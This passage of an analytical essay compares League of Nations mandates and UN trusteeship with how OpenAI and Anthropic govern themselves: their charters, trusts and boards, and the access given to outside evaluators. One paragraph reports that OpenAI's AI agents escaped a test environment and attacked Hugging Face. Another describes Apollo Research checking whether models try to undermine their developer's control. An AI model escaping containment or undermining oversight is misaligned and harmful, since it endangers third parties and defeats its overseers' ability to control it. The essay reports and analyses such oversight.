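India and African states used the UN for purposes Smuts would have hated, so the founders' racism did not determine what the institutions later did. It does affect who deserves credit for what they did. If Getachew and Mazower are right, anti-colonial governments changed the meaning of self-determination, so supervisors were not simply carrying out an old promise.

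William Bain's objection to trusteeship would apply even to a system without racism. In *The idea of trusteeship in international society*, he defines trusteeship as responsibility for people "deemed to be incapable of directing their own affairs" without harming themselves. In his later book, *Between Anarchy and Society*, he concludes that trusteeship is incompatible with human dignity and equality. If people are equals, they are entitled to run their own affairs, even badly. A trustee overrides that right for their own good, so even a trustee who governs well wrongs them. Immanuel Kant had made a similar point in 1793, when he called paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable.

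A defender of trusteeship has to challenge this argument's premises, because no evidence about land or schools in Tanganyika could refute it. Comparing peoples to children is a weak way to do so. Children have guardians without losing their equal worth because they really cannot yet manage alone, but the governments that wanted to rule these peoples also judged whether they were ready to govern themselves.

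Consent is a better answer to Bain's objection. In *Between Anarchy and Society*, a review of Bain's book, Lang (2004) notes that the UN called its work in Cambodia, East Timor and Kosovo "peace building." The East Timorese had voted for independence in a UN-organized referendum before the UN took over the territory's government. A temporary administration that most people want is closer to an agent than a guardian. Few mandates had that kind of consent, so Bain's objection remains strong against the system that existed.

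Annexation was the likely alternative to the mandates in 1919, and Bain can accept that it would have been worse. His argument shows that trusteeship wronged the people under it, but it doesn't show that the League had a better option the victors would have accepted.

### What would count as success

The mandatory powers wanted other people to accept their rule as legitimate. The system failed by that standard, especially in the Middle East, where Pedersen says most inhabitants never accepted the powers' claim to legitimacy.

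The clearest achievement of international supervision was preventing annexation, and Callahan and Pedersen largely agree on this. The Nation reports that the League Council criticized Belgium's attempt in 1925 to join the administration of Ruanda-Urundi to the Congo's. South Africa never got legal title to South West Africa.

Kettering University's *Examining global forces* presents the essay collection that Callahan co-edited as showing that international oversight worked. The editors argue that the well-being of colonial peoples became a shared responsibility. Governments did increasingly accept this in principle, but someone living under forced labor would reasonably want a stricter test. By that test, supervision succeeded only if mandates had better results than similar colonies and supervision was the reason. The available comparisons do not establish either.

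If the aim was self-rule, trust territories should have become independent earlier than nearby colonies. The dates give only partial support:

| Trust territory | Independence | Nearby colony | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togoland (French) | 1960 | Dahomey | 1960 |
| Cameroons (French) | 1960 | Gabon | 1960 |
| Tanganyika | 1961 | Kenya | 1963 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | 1962 | Belgian Congo | 1960 |
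| New Guinea | 1975 | Papua | 1975 |
| Western Samoa | 1962 | Cook Islands | 1965 (self-government only) |
| Nauru | 1968 | Gilbert Islands, including Ocean Island | 1979 |

In Africa, trust status made little difference to when territories became independent. Western Samoa and Nauru were the first two Pacific island countries to become independent in the twentieth century, which suggests that trust status mattered more in that region. But Western Samoa also had a long-established movement for self-government, and Nauru had income from phosphate.

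These dates could understate the effect of supervision if progress toward self-rule in trust territories sped it up in neighboring colonies. France made Togoland an autonomous republic in 1956, two years before most of its African colonies gained that status. Still, India and Indonesia, which were never mandates, had become independent in the 1940s, so other forces were already ending colonial rule.

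Nationalist movements deserve more of the credit for ending the trusteeship system. According to Mulaj, the historian Gordon Morrell notes that many nationalists fought to erase the distinction between a trust territory and a colony because they wanted both to end quickly. The Soviet Union and anti-colonial governments used the Trusteeship Council to attack the West. Independence came partly over the objections of officials who wanted trusteeship to succeed through gradual development and feared that fast independence would bring poverty and violence.

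The Cold War made Western governments more anxious to win African and Asian support, but it also helped to delay independence in Namibia and gave the United States a reason to keep the Pacific islands. Supervision gave nationalists a platform and made annexation harder, but they still had to make foreign rule too difficult to continue.

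## AI companies that say they act for humanity

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), say they work for the benefit of humanity, and both have set up legal structures to hold themselves to this. Like the governments that held League mandates, they promise to act for people who did not appoint them, so the same questions apply to them. However, a company is not a colonial government, and neither OpenAI's Charter nor Anthropic's description of its trust mentions the mandates.

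### OpenAI's "fiduciary duty"

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders thought a charity would best ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a company director, must act loyally for someone else. OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it. The Charter names no one outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies.

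OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and in 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and the nonprofit kept control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares, which OpenAI said would give the nonprofit more resources for charity.

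The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets the main conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not profits. The nonprofit alone appoints those directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the mission or in control of the company.

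Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Its board had tried once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, investors objected, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The board had the legal power to remove him, but employees and investors had more influence over the outcome.

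Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raised more specific objections. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board in a year. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed to caution. Because that money would go to charity, the conflict is between two public purposes and does not involve the private profit that trust law forbids.

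Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its powers. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign in September 2026 that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI had also not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had agreed to do within a year of the restructuring.

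By then the arrangement had faced a serious test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about similar failures before.

OpenAI's promises have also become vaguer. In 2026 it published new principles that often replace its own commitments with suggestions for the whole industry, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Demystify's blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* notes that the new principles omit the sentence about fiduciary duty and the promise to help a rival. The California agreement still obliges OpenAI to publish the 2018 Charter, so the new text does not simply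 replace it. But Not For Private Gain says OpenAI would have to write the promise to help a rival into its certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding, and OpenAI did not do so.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company thought this legal form was not enough. Directors may consider the public, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public has no contract through which to bargain with a company over harm. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on people without such contracts and thought the law had not adapted to this.

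Anthropic gave a special class of shares to a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), these shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic said they would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees do not run the company, so they are closer to the League Council than to a mandatory.

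Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Anthropic later announced a new trustee, it added that they do this "in consultation with" the company. Under the League, governments that held mandates also had a vote in the Council that chose the Commission's members, but they could not fill the Commission alone.

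The trustees can change the arrangement if Anthropic's board or the other stockholders agree. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and says such a structure is rarely right the first time.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, objects that Anthropic had not published the trust's details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The version on LessWrong, a discussion site, quotes a report that Amazon and Google, two large investors, own no voting shares and so could not help form a supermajority. That reduces the danger, but outsiders cannot tell how secure the trustees are without knowing the required majority and who holds the votes. By contrast, a mandatory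 power could not, at least on paper, change its mandate without the League Council's consent.

### Who can complain or sue

| | League mandate | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who named the beneficiary? | The victors of the First World War | The company's founders | The company |
| Can beneficiaries complain? | Yes, by petition through the mandatory | No set procedure | No set procedure |
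| Who can sue? | Other League members, but not over the inhabitants' treatment after the 1966 ruling | State attorneys general | Stockholders |
| Who can remove those in charge? | The Covenant did not say | The nonprofit's board, and stockholders within limits | The trust and stockholders, each for the directors they elect |

The table covers only the enforcement of each promise to its beneficiary. People can still sue either company under ordinary law, for example over a defective product.

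OpenAI's nonprofit status gives humanity a kind of representative. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity." An attorney general can go to court, which the Permanent Mandates Commission never could. OpenAI has agreed that a San Francisco court will settle disputes under the California agreement.

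But only Delaware's voters elect Delaware's attorney general, and California's attorney general signed the agreement on behalf of the people of California. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta can write to either office but cannot force it to act or vote out the attorney general. California and OpenAI can also end their agreement by mutual consent, without asking any other beneficiary.

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust," which exists to carry out an aim rather than to hold property for particular beneficiaries. Delaware law generally lets only stockholders with at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation's shares sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. A private person who sued either company on humanity's behalf could face the same obstacle that defeated the Banabans in *Tito v. Waddell*, where the judge recognized a governmental duty to them that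 they could not enforce.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Until recently, companies had considerable control over what outside testers published. When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated an OpenAI model in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR, 2026). In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September.

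Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company said it wanted to answer publicly for its decisions but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Dmytro Sizov (2026) describes the terms on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

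OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce has six weeks with selected models and records, and OpenAI approves its staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full report will go to the nonprofit's safety committee.

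Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo and Transluce may both explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions.

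Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the program but argued that it broke Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Anthropic also says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for evaluators' access and reporting, and no settled way to fund their work.

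Anthropic's terms have already caused a dispute. METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in its research. A British House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the redacted material could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

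The British Phosphate Commissioners also kept their full accounts from the Trusteeship Council. Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy, since publishing research methods could speed up the AI race it says it wants to slow. But giving a parliamentary committee a confidential copy would carry much less of that risk.

These evaluators can see far more than the Mandates Commission could. But the Commission did not need a mandatory's permission to exist, and a mandatory could reply to its observations but not delete them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The last point is the most serious, because it would apply to any evaluator a company invites in. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but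 a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

### Where the comparison fails

Neither company governs a people by force. Mandatories taxed the inhabitants, policed them and sometimes bombed them, whereas people can refuse to use a company's products. Even when they cannot avoid the effects, as Anthropic acknowledges in its argument about the general public, they are exposed to a risk rather than ruled.

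AI companies are also subject to national law, and a legislature can regulate them, fine them or close them down. The mandatories were states that made the law in their territories, and nobody could readily compel them to obey the League. Weaknesses in a company's own structure are therefore less serious than similar weaknesses were in a mandate, at least for people whose governments have power over the company.

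"Humanity" is also an unusual beneficiary because it includes the trustee. The people of Nauru could point to phosphate that had gone to Australian farmers, who were not beneficiaries of the trust. But an AI company's founders, employees and investors are part of humanity, so the company can count their gains as benefits to its beneficiary. Almost any decision will help some people and harm others, so it is hard to prove that a company has been disloyal to humanity as a whole. The same difficulty arose in Palestine, where Britain had duties to only two groups.

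The Covenant described the mandates' inhabitants as unfit to govern themselves, but the AI companies do not claim this about humanity. William Bain's objection that trusteeship denies people's equality therefore applies to them less directly. The objection is stronger when a company decides for everyone else how much danger is acceptable, because the people who bear the risk could make that decision through their own governments.
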